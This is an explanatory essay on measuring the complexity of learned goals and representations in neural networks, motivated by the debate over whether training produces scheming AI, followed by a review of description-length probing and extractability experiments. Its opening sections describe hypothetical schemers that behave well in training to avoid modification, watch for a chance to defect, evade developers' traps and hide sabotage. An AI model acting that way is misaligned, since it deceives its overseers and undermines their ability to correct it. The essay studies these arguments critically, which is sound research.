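# Measuring the complexity of a learned goal or representation inside a neural network

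## Why arguments about deceptive AI need a measure of complexity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; a large language model can have around a trillion. Developers start with random parameter values and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's error on training examples or increase its reward. The resulting network does well on the training tasks, but the developers do not know how it does so, and usually many different internal arrangements would have scored the same.

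So the score alone does not determine which arrangement SGD produces. One popular idea is that simplicity also matters, and that, other things equal, training may drift towards whatever is simpler for a network to learn. Some AI safety researchers have used this idea to argue that training will tend to produce systems that deceive their developers. Critics reply that the biases of real training work against deception. Neither side has had much quantitative evidence, although several ways of measuring complexity inside a network now exist.

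### Goals, representations and deception

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The network has a *representation* of a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, when an observer could work out that property from the activations alone.

A *learned goal* is harder to define. Roughly, it is an outcome that a trained network's behaviour steers towards in many situations, including some not seen in training, and that nobody wrote into its code. Researchers disagree about whether the network must also contain an identifiable component that is the goal.

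Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a detailed report on the arguments about deception, uses the toy case of a model that developers train to collect gold coins. If the model wants the coins for their own sake, it has an *aligned goal*, the one its designers intended. If it wants gold objects of any kind, it has a *substitute goal*, which earns much the same reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere, with no deception involved. If it wants something quite different, such as the most hydrogen possible, and collects coins only because a model that behaves well avoids modification and may later get the chance to act freely, it has a *deceptive goal* and is a *schemer*. On the training levels, all of these models collect every coin and get the same reward.

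### Counting, simplicity and speed

The *counting argument* compares how many goals would lead a model to earn high reward with and without scheming. Without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, the intended one or something close to it. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond training, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. There are therefore "more" schemers among the networks that earn high reward, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and puts more trust in a "hazy" one, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should give the possibility significant weight unless we have some explanation of why training avoids them. He grants that this is not especially principled.

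The *simplicity argument* adds the claim that SGD favours simpler algorithms. Many goals can motivate scheming, so SGD can produce a schemer with the simplest of them, whereas an aligned model must have the intended goal, which may be very intricate if it is something like acting in accordance with human values. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has given a toy version in which a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal, and only the goal's complexity differs between an aligned model and a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that the split is so clean, since reasoning about when to deceive may need parameters of its own. He also points out the awkward implication that, if SGD favours simple goals strongly enough, it should produce schemers that want whatever is simplest, which might be hydrogen, even when training was entirely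 about gold coins.

The *speed argument*, by contrast, is a reason to expect training to favour an aligned model over a schemer. A schemer has to do reasoning that an aligned model can skip. It must work out that good behaviour in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time to defect has come, while developers may be setting traps for it. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. All of this takes computation that it could have used for the task.

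Carlsmith uses rough numbers to compare what a schemer gains in simplicity from its simpler goal with what it loses in speed from extra reasoning. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it has at least 10,000 of them. One such concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. The simpler goal saves even less if the network can store a goal as a pointer to knowledge it already has. Now suppose a model performs up to 10,000 serial steps per input and uses ten of them to decide to play along, which is 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, but he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how early developers stop training. He is also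 comparing a share of parameters with a share of computation, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

### What "simpler" might mean

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about which notion of simplicity they use, and he distinguishes two that people tend to conflate. *Re-writing simplicity*, the notion Hubinger relies on, is the length of the network's algorithm if it were written in a programming language such as Python. This definition assumes that the algorithm can be described at a more abstract level than the network's weights, and the length depends on the programming language.

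*Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this notion because it drops the arbitrary step of translation and because parameters are a real constraint on SGD. A network that uses fewer of them on one job has more for others, which should raise its reward. He finds this the most compelling reason to think that SGD selects for simplicity at all. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity.

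Carlsmith suspects that some writers assume simplicity is one objective thing that every metric measures with some error. He calls this view "simplicity realism" and does not assume it. His impression is that different metrics often give similar results, though this could have many explanations. Running two metrics on the same networks would test whether they agree.

Carlsmith also warns against a usage of "simple" that makes the argument circular. Suppose each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. One can call "the murderer is a man" a simpler hypothesis than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", meaning only that more of the thousand fit it. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". In this sense, simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition, so saying that schemers are simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. Occam's razor is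 the substantive principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable, so it needs a notion of simplicity defined independently of probability.

### The objection that nobody has named a formalism

The sharpest criticism came from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They parody the counting argument by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion, that SGD should select networks that merely memorise their training data. Networks that generalise must implement fairly specific functions, while networks that memorise can do anything on new inputs, so there are "more" memorising networks. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 examples. The share of these functions that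 gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the real network generalised. Bad solutions are also within reach. In an experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and these networks were close in parameter space to the good ones that SGD ordinarily finds.

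Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous and that it is unclear which notion of simplicity, if any, matters for training. If "simple" means "has a short description", it implies "likely" only in a language that already gives short descriptions to likely things, which is Carlsmith's circularity again. If it means the actual biases of network training, they think the evidence points against scheming, because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, and a schemer has to switch its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. They also reject the idea of a "goal slot" whose contents one could swap while leaving the rest of the model alone, and see goals as a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. If they are right, there may be no separate object whose complexity one could measure, only the complexity of the whole network's behaviour. In the discussion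 below the essay, Belrose wrote that she knew of no actual mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming.

Several replies in that thread accept that counting functions is a mistake but deny that the better arguments ever did so. According to Hubinger, one should count algorithms or parameter settings, and simple functions have many more of those. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 bits inside a network specify its goal, and that one goal needs only the first 10. The other 90 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings implement that goal, a share of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A goal that needs 20 bits has a share of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Counting this way favours generalising over memorising, since a short rule leaves more bits free than a long table of answers. It also makes the counting and simplicity arguments two sides of the same coin, as the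 researcher Steven Byrnes put it in a later comment. In his illustration, the counting argument is that the list of sentences "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is far longer than the list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is", followed by whatever bits happen to be in memory, is a shorter specification than one that spells out helpfulness.

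This repairs the logic, but the premises are still unsettled. Belrose answered that deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed size and running time, not over programs of varying length. Hubinger nearly agreed, saying he would gladly count over real parameter space but that nobody understood it well enough to do so effectively.

The dispute has continued. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares it with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint within the disc, because each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. "A random goal" is similarly ambiguous until someone specifies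 how the goal is drawn. One commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy only a tiny part of almost any space one might choose. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and that most DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would presumably not produce legs, yet evolution readily produced animals with legs.

### Bits as a common currency

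These arguments lack a unit of complexity. The usual proposal is *description length*, the number of bits (binary digits) needed to transmit something under a code that sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. Codes and probabilities are interchangeable here. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that, by the Kraft inequality, any probability distribution over a list of possible messages has a lossless code that uses −log₂ P(a) bits for message a (ignoring rounding). A message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

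To compare explanations of some data one uses a *two-part code*. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then transmits the data D with the help of that hypothesis, and the total cost is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L stands for length in bits. The second term is −log₂ P(D|H), so a hypothesis that predicts the data well makes the data cheap to send. The first term charges for the hypothesis itself. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses the example of fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial with enough terms passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits to write down, while a straight line is cheap and leaves large errors to transmit. The minimum usually falls at something in between.

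Two of Grünwald's example sequences, each 10,000 bits long, illustrate the calculation. The first has 0s and 1s in no particular order, with about four times as many 0s as 1s, say 8,000 and 2,000. Under the hypothesis that each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.2, each 1 takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and each 0 takes log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits. The total is 7,219 bits, compared with 10,000 if the sequence is sent literally. The receiver also needs the number 0.2. For well-behaved statistical models with k parameters and n observations, encoding the parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. Here, leaving out the constant, that is half of log₂ 10,000, or about 7 bits. The second sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. The frequency hypothesis compresses it poorly because it ignores order, but a one-line program can print the whole sequence. His version of that program has 43 characters,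 or 344 bits at 8 bits each.

| Sequence | Code | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 zeros and 2,000 ones, unordered | literal copy | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 8,000 zeros and 2,000 ones, unordered | frequency of 1s | 7 | 7,219 | 7,226 |
| 0001 repeated 2,500 times | frequency of 1s | 7 | 8,113 | 8,120 |
| 0001 repeated 2,500 times | short program | 344 | 0 | 344 |

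The repeating sequence is the more complex of the two under the frequency code but by far the simpler under a code that allows programs, even though the sequences are the same in both rows.

The (k/2) log₂ n term also measures Carlsmith's parameter simplicity in bits, but only for regular models, and even for those, counting parameters alone can mislead. Grünwald reports a comparison of two laws from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens', that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Each has two free parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better in 67% of trials, because it can match more patterns.

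The most general code lets the hypothesis be any computer program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. K(x) depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that the two values differ by at most c for every string. For long strings c hardly matters. Grünwald points out that this bound helps little with small samples, and that no program can compute K for every string.

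The constant c can change which of two goals counts as simpler. Suppose goal A is d bits more complex than goal B in one language. Switching to another language can add up to c bits to B's complexity and subtract up to c from A's, so the ranking is certain to hold only if d is greater than 2c. An interpreter for one language written in another can easily be tens of thousands of bits long. A claim that a deceptive goal is a few dozen bits simpler than an aligned one therefore means nothing until its author names the language, which supports Carlsmith's worry about when such constants can be ignored.

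Under a two-part code, an aligned model and a schemer that give identical outputs on every training example have the same L(D|H), so the comparison between them depends entirely on L(H). Grünwald identifies the choice of code for L(H) as a problem with the simple two-part method, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Later versions of the theory avoid this problem by giving a single code to a whole family of hypotheses, such as all third-degree polynomials. That helps with choosing between families but much less with comparing two particular goals.

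Any workable code still yields a bound. For every computable probability model P, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out,

K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x) + a constant,

so each description that researchers find puts a ceiling on the true complexity. It never supplies a floor. If one goal has a ceiling of 500 bits and another a ceiling of 800, the second may still be the simpler, with a short description that nobody has found.

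Practical measures use a particular code, or a substitute for one, and apply it to a part of the network that researchers can access. To measure the readout of a concept, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and calculate how many bits it needs to transmit which inputs have a given property. Others look at the parameters around a trained network. If most nearby settings behave almost as the network does, its parameters can be specified roughly, which takes few bits. The local learning coefficient, local volume and compressibility are different attempts to measure this. Some researchers instead count how many features a concept or behaviour uses. These features are recurring patterns in the activations, found by a sparse autoencoder that learns to reconstruct each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

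## How easily a concept can be read out: description-length probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. The usual method is to run sentences through the model, record the activations for each word, and train a probe to predict the word's part of speech from them. The model's parameters stay fixed. Even if the probe labels 97% of new words correctly, that may not be enough to conclude that the model represents parts of speech. Similarly, if probes score higher on some concepts than others, the model may not represent those concepts better.

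### Why accuracy misleads

A probe can also learn the task itself. If the activations reveal which word they belong to, a probe with enough parameters can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a *control task*, the researcher assigns each distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. Nobody trained the language model on these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were more selective than small neural networks with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

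Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a model represents. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones, so judging by accuracy, ELMo represents the random labels better. They also made a copy of ELMo with random weights in every layer above the lowest. A probe on the first of these random layers still scored 95.7% on parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the same layer of the trained model.

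Control tasks have problems too. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) therefore objects that the best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's label, which makes it an odd comparison for a task about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Activations reveal a lot about which word is present, and in a control task the word determines the label.

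Researchers still use these controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the check on whether high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity. A more careful version targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its own success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can exploit only position. A probe that beats this control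 must therefore distinguish successful states from failed ones at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov evaluate probes by description length instead of accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations for n words and the correct label for each. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, Bob can guess the rest after a few examples, and Alice needs to send few additional bits.

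Their *online code* works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a way of dividing the labels into growing blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block literally, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both of them train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same data and the same seed, so they end up with identical probes and Alice never has to transmit any weights.
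4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the positions at which blocks end, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs over every block after the first. In Voita and Titov's experiments the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time.

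The benchmark is the *uniform code*, which sends every label uncompressed and takes n log₂ K bits. Dividing this length by L_online gives the *compression ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the activations did not help compress the labels, and higher ratios mean the concept is more *extractable*.

In a made-up example, 1,024 words each have a yes-or-no label for concept A and another for concept B. The uniform code uses one bit per label, or 1,024 bits for each concept.

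| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label, A | Block cost, A | Bits per label, B | Block cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | nothing | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 17–32 | 16 labels | 0.80 | 12.8 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 33–64 | 32 labels | 0.50 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 32.0 |
| 65–128 | 64 labels | 0.30 | 19.2 | 0.95 | 60.8 |
| 129–256 | 128 labels | 0.20 | 25.6 | 0.80 | 102.4 |
| 257–512 | 256 labels | 0.15 | 38.4 | 0.50 | 128.0 |
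| 513–1,024 | 512 labels | 0.10 | 51.2 | 0.10 | 51.2 |
| Total | | | 179.2 | | 406.4 |

After 512 labels, both probes need 0.10 bits per label, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 93% on the right answer. Testing only the final probes would therefore show no difference between the concepts. But A has a compression ratio of 5.7 and B only 2.5, because the probe for B needed many more examples before it predicted the labels well.

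The same numbers show roughly how many bits the probe itself accounts for. If Bob had the finished probe from the start and each label took 0.10 bits, all 1,024 labels would take 102.4 bits. The remaining 76.8 bits for A and 304 bits for B are the extra bits needed to learn the rule.

The *variational code* charges for the probe directly. It is a version of the two-part code in which the hypothesis is the probe's weights θ. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, so Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over weights, and Alice chooses a second distribution β that leaves each weight as vague as the predictions allow. The cost is

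L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations and label of word i. The first term measures how far β departs from α, and it is the price of the probe. Weights that can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions cost almost nothing. The second term is the average cost of the labels, using weights drawn from β. Minimising the total also prunes the probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 33 and 49 of them for real parts of speech, but 214 and 137 for random ones.

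Both codes separated the real task from the control at every layer, by a factor of at least 1.6. These are the results for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The random labels have longer descriptions at higher layers, probably because the upper layers mix in context and make it harder to tell which word is present. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at the lowest layer. Accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by description length did not.

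The codes agree well but not perfectly. One exception is layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code needed fewer kilobits with the trained model than with the randomised one (55 against 65), but the variational code needed more (56.8 against 54.3).

### Does extractability predict which feature a network uses?

A measure of complexity matters to the argument about deception only if it helps predict what training will produce. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this kind of prediction for fine-tuning, in which developers take a network already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a specific task.

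They started from a known failure of BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning, BERT often predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment". Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, so the model relies on word overlap even though it also encodes the better feature.

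The proposed explanation is that the better feature is harder to extract. Lovering and colleagues call the feature that determines the label the *target* feature t, and one that only tends to accompany it a *spurious* feature s. They measure *relative extractability* as MDL(s)/MDL(t), where MDL is the length of the online code. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one. If concept A in the worked example were spurious and B were the target, the ratio would be 179.2/406.4, or 0.44, so the spurious feature would be easier to extract.

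They also varied how well the training data distinguished the two features. At first, every training example contained both features or neither, so a network could get a perfect score by relying on either one. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with "s-only" examples, in which the spurious feature appears without the target. A network that relies on the spurious feature gets only these examples wrong.

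In a synthetic version, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, relative extractability was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were s-only. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was 0.001, and the network failed to learn the target even when a large share of the examples contradicted a rule based on the spurious feature.

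The larger test had five models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 sets of artificial English sentences. The target feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature that the sentence starts with a word such as "often". For each pair of features, the test measured the smallest share of s-only examples at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was relatively easy to extract, the models used it even without s-only examples, when nothing in the training data favoured it over the spurious feature.

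This result has three limitations. For RoBERTa, the description length of the spurious feature alone predicted the outcome about as well (−0.73), so the ratio does not always add much. The study also measured extractability by training the whole network on each feature, so the measure mostly reflects how quickly the network learns each feature separately, rather than how easily the feature can be read out of a fixed representation. That makes it less surprising that extractability predicts which feature the network uses when both are available. Finally, the evidence is correlational, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not change a feature's extractability to see whether its use changed too.

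### The same test under reinforcement learning

Arguments about learned goals mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and receives a reward for them. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*.

They gave GPT-2, a small language model, the openings of film reviews to continue. Each opening could contain a target feature, a spurious feature, both or neither. The model earned reward for positive text when the target was present and for negative text otherwise, as scored by a second model trained to recognise sentiment. No training prompt contained only the spurious feature, so a policy that follows that feature can earn exactly as much as one that follows the target. Such a policy has something like a substitute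 goal.

These are the six sentiment tasks:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Starts with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Contains "$", placed after any "#" | Contains "#" | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
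| Contains "$", placed before any "#" | Contains "#" | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

Cruz and colleagues trained models with no s-only prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained just one of the two features. Average reward rose with relative extractability. They describe the correlations as statistically significant but show them only as plots, without coefficients. Models also needed less contrary evidence in training when relative extractability was higher. To earn high reward on s-only prompts, a model needed an s-only share of 50% when the target was the number of spaces, 5% when it was the rating, 1% when it was the word "film", and none for the most extractable targets. Four further tasks, in which toxicity replaced sentiment, showed the same trend across ratios from 0.29 to 3.42.

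This result is useful but limited. There are only ten tasks, and those at the ends of the range use the number of spaces, which the researchers chose because the model can hardly extract it. The results for prompts with only the target feature were mixed. In most tasks with hard targets, s-only examples taught the model to ignore the spurious feature but not to respond when only the target was present. When the target was the number of spaces and s-only examples were very common, the model seems to have learned to produce negative text whatever the prompt.

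Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They defend this as normal practice, since developers do not use models whose training has failed, but the finding therefore applies only to successful runs. They tested one pair of features at a time on a model that is tiny by today's standards, and they warn that larger models with many competing features may behave in more complicated ways.

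### A feature can be easy to read and still not drive behaviour

A low description length for a feature in a trained model does not show that the model relies on that feature. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied versions of BERT that they had trained to avoid shortcuts such as word overlap. In these methods, a weaker model learns the shortcut, and the main model's training then puts less weight on examples that the shortcut gets right.

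One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any string of words it contains. On counterexamples to this, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning was right 6.5% of the time, and the most robust debiased version 57.6%. But a linear probe could read the shortcut more easily from the debiased model. The compression ratio, which is higher when the shortcut is easier to read, was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 after debiasing.

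A model's robustness correlated positively with the extractability of the shortcut in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with correlations from 0.289 to 0.757. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.257. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual numbers mean little. On one dataset, two methods made the model more robust without making the shortcut easier to extract. More convincingly, extractability rose when Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of a single debiasing method. This may be because a network has to detect a shortcut in order to discount it, but these experiments do not test that explanation.

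This is compatible with the fine-tuning results, because Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before fine-tuning and used it to predict the outcome. Extractability measured after fine-tuning shows only what information is available. Even if a probe can easily read from a trained model whether an input is a test, the model may not use that information.

Extractability predicts performance only when the task calls for the feature. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 search models that differed only in random initialization and data order. They measured how easily a probe could read a person's gender and occupation from each model's representation of a biography. These measurements correlated little with performance on most standard search benchmarks, but strongly with performance on a set of questions that specify gender, such as one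 about a country's first female prime minister. Deleting the gender information cut performance on those questions by about five points and did not affect similar questions without gender. The models also performed unequally on questions about men and about women, but this gap remained after the deletion, so easily readable gender information did not cause it.

### What the number depends on

These studies measure "extractability" with different codes. Voita and Titov used small neural networks as probes, Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes, and Lovering and colleagues retrained the whole model. A different probe might find a shorter code for the same concept, so each figure is an upper bound. None of the figures includes the computation that earlier layers did to produce the representation.

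The upper bound can be far too high. In the synthetic experiment with matching first and last numbers, the online code for the target took 398 kilobits, although sending the 200,000 binary labels literally would take only 200. Lovering and colleagues traced this to probes that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes. Cruz and colleagues measured the same four synthetic features with a different kind of network and a vocabulary of ten digits instead of 50,000 symbols. The order of the features was the same, but the lowest ratio was 0.29 instead of 0.001, so the size of a ratio means little outside the set-up that produced it.

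Small changes to the measure can also change the correlation. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a closely related measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation strengthened from −0.67 to −0.81 for T5 and weakened from −0.82 to −0.64 for BERT. For a simpler model with no contextual pretraining, the correlation went from −0.58 to 0.02. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) observes that the usual definition of probing can lead to paradoxical results, and proposes a framework focused on which tasks a representation makes easy to learn.

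The number of labels also affects the comparison. In the worked example, if Alice sends another 100,000 labels for each concept at 0.10 bits each, the totals become about 10,179 and 10,406 bits. The ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.98, although the network hasn't changed. If the probe for B instead improved to 0.05 bits per label while the one for A stayed at 0.10, B would count as the simpler concept after about 4,500 more labels.

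*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) suggests fixing a tolerated loss in advance and counting how many examples the probe needs to reach it. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits per label, the probe needs 32 examples for concept A and 256 for concept B. This count doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the tolerance the researcher chooses. At 0.10 bits per label, the probe needs 512 examples for either concept.

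The most serious limit for the argument about goals is that a probe needs labels. In the experiments above, researchers invented the features and so knew which inputs had them. For Carlsmith's coin-collecting model, researchers could similarly label each scene by whether it contains a gold coin and whether it contains any gold object, then compare how easily a probe reads each concept from the network before the network is trained on the task. That would roughly estimate how easily a goal could point to knowledge the network already has. They would need some scenes with a gold object but no gold coin, because every gold coin is also a gold object and the ordinary training levels may contain nothing else made of gold.

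A deceptive goal is harder to label than a property of the input. Researchers can label inputs that mention hydrogen, or that come from a test rather than real use, and measure how easily a probe can extract those properties. But whether a model values good behavior for its own sake or uses it to get something else later is a property of the model. A single network therefore provides no examples with and without a deceptive goal for training a probe, unless its motives vary between inputs and researchers already know which inputs involve deception.

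## The difference between reading a representation and computing it

Even with perfect labels, a probe measures only a property's *readout complexity*, which is how hard it is to extract the property from existing activations. The property's *computational complexity* is the depth, width and circuitry the network used to produce those activations from its input. A property can have low complexity by one measure and high complexity by the other.

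### Easy to read, costly to produce

Suppose a network's input is 20 bits, and one activation late in the network is 1 when the input has an odd number of 1s and 0 when it has an even number. This property is called *parity*, and a linear probe needs only that one activation to predict it. Under the online code, Alice would send about one bit per label for the first few labels and almost nothing for the rest, so parity would appear about as simple as a property can be.

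Yet flipping any one of the 20 bits flips the parity, so the network has to use all of them. If all inputs are equally likely, someone who knows 19 of the bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. Each bit on its own is also uncorrelated with the parity, so a linear probe on the raw bits minimises its log loss by always giving both answers a probability of 50%. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result with images. When the task was to tell whether three handwritten digits added up to an odd number, linear models barely beat chance, while a network with one hidden layer reached almost 80% accuracy. With a single digit, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

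How much computation parity needs depends on whether one counts units, layers or lines of code. Parity depends only on the number of 1s, so a network can add up the bits and then apply a zigzag function to the total. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that for 20 bits, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units is enough. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) A different network could combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five layers. A Python program can compute parity in one short line.

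None of this shows that training would find the solution. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained with a noisy version of gradient descent, the number of steps needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits in it, even though a small network can express it. For almost all parameter settings, the gradient is so small that the parameters wander at random. The theorem doesn't cover 20-bit parities, since even for a run of 1,000 steps it requires at least 125 bits. But it shows that a function can have a short description and take little computation to run, and still be very hard for gradient descent to learn.

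Networks can learn smaller parities, but they may represent them weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to report both the value of one bit and the parity of four others. It got both right every time on new inputs. But the single bit explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the parity did, and the two main directions of variation contained almost no information about the parity. Shifting the activations along the direction for either property flipped the network's answer about that property but not the other, so the network was using both. Judging a property's importance by its prominence in the activations would have missed the parity, which takes more computation.

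### Cheap to produce, hard to read

Conversely, a single elementary step can make a feature unreadable to a linear probe. Suppose one input bit, F, is 1 when a text is in French, and another bit, R, is random. The next layer keeps R and replaces F with a bit D that is 1 when F and R differ. F is still fully recoverable, because it is 1 exactly when R and D differ. But F is uncorrelated with both R and D, so a linear probe again does best by always predicting a 50% probability. A slightly larger probe, with two ReLU units, would recover F perfectly.

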